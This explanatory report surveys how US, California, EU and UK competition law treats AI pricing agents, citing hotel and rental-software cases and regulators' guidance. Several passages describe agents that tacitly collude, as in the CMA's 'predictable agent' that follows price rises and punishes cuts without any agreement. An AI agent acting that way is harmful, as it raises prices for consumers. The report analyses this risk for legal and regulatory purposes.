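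Joint safety rules among AI developers, such as a promise not to train agents to deceive, raise a related antitrust question. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, the Chamber asked antitrust experts whether AI firms that agree to slow down for safety need special protection (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). An agreement not to deceive seems easier to defend than one about how hard agents may bargain, which is close to an agreement on price.

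### Competition law in late 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies only to agreements. The Third Circuit explained that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement. Plaintiffs also need other evidence, such as signs of a motive to conspire or of conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market. Two owners who separately decide to make their pricing agents less aggressive have not agreed to anything, so this law would usually not apply to them.

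Antitrust law can apply to firms that use the same software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, the hotels allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into one program, knowing that their competitors did the same. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more. The pandemic and inflation could explain part of this, but at this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true. The supplier's former vice president had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a vendor wrote the same advice into several competitors' prompts, a court might treat it as similar evidence.

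The case was the first of its kind to survive dismissal in a federal appeals court, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case.

The government has so far relied on civil cases. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department recently reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord that used RealPage's software, and that a court let a group of states continue their own case. By mid-2026 the department had not brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*.

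Glad described how prosecutors might approach language models. Most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so competitors could make one model the centre of a cartel by sharing confidential data with it, knowing that others do the same. Glad said of prompts that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

California's *AB 325* (2025) is more specific. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. Because it covers recommendations on output as well as price, it could apply to quantity markets too. But it does not define "coerce", as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes, and it is unclear whether the word covers a scoring system like the one alleged in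 Atlantic City. Firms that use only their own pricing tools are unaffected, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

In 2026 California also extended its antitrust law to the conduct of single firms for the first time. Courts have yet to decide whether the new law covers a firm that instructs its agent to drive out a rival.

EU law reaches somewhat further because it forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case, about a shared online booking system, firms could be liable without an explicit agreement unless they publicly distanced themselves or told the authorities (Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*). Under the European Commission's guidelines, pricing practices that are illegal offline are probably illegal online too (Lexgo's *Agentic AI*). Paul Weiss reports that the Commission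 is conducting several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. An EU official told a conference that a large-scale exercise had found possible "red flags", according to MLex.

Firms in the EU may still adapt independently to what their rivals do, so agents that learn to keep prices high without contact remain a difficult case. The Commission's chief competition economist has said the risk calls for "serious reflections" (MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*).

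The UK's market investigation power is the legal power best suited to dealing with distorted objectives, because the CMA can use it without proving that firms reached a common understanding. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a "predictable agent", an algorithm that follows price increases and punishes price cuts without any agreement between firms. A market investigation may allow the CMA to fix a market where this happens. The CMA also advises firms to test how their pricing software responds to different prompts and to add explicit instructions against collusion. In March 2026 it opened its first major case on information sharing through algorithms, which concerns hotels.

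The CMA also cites research by Keppo and colleagues, who found that AI agents are less likely to collude when there are more of them and they are more varied. A regulator could therefore keep several vendors in the market to make it harder to soften competition, and would not need to read anyone's prompts to do so.

The table shows whether each law could apply to a firm that gives its pricing agent a softer objective without any contact with its rivals.

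| Law | What it covers | Could it reach the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements, including those made through shared software | No |
| California's AB 325 | Shared algorithms used in a conspiracy or imposed by coercion | No |
| EU ban on cartels | Agreements and concerted practices | Probably not |
| UK market investigations | Markets where competition works badly, with or without an agreement | Possibly |
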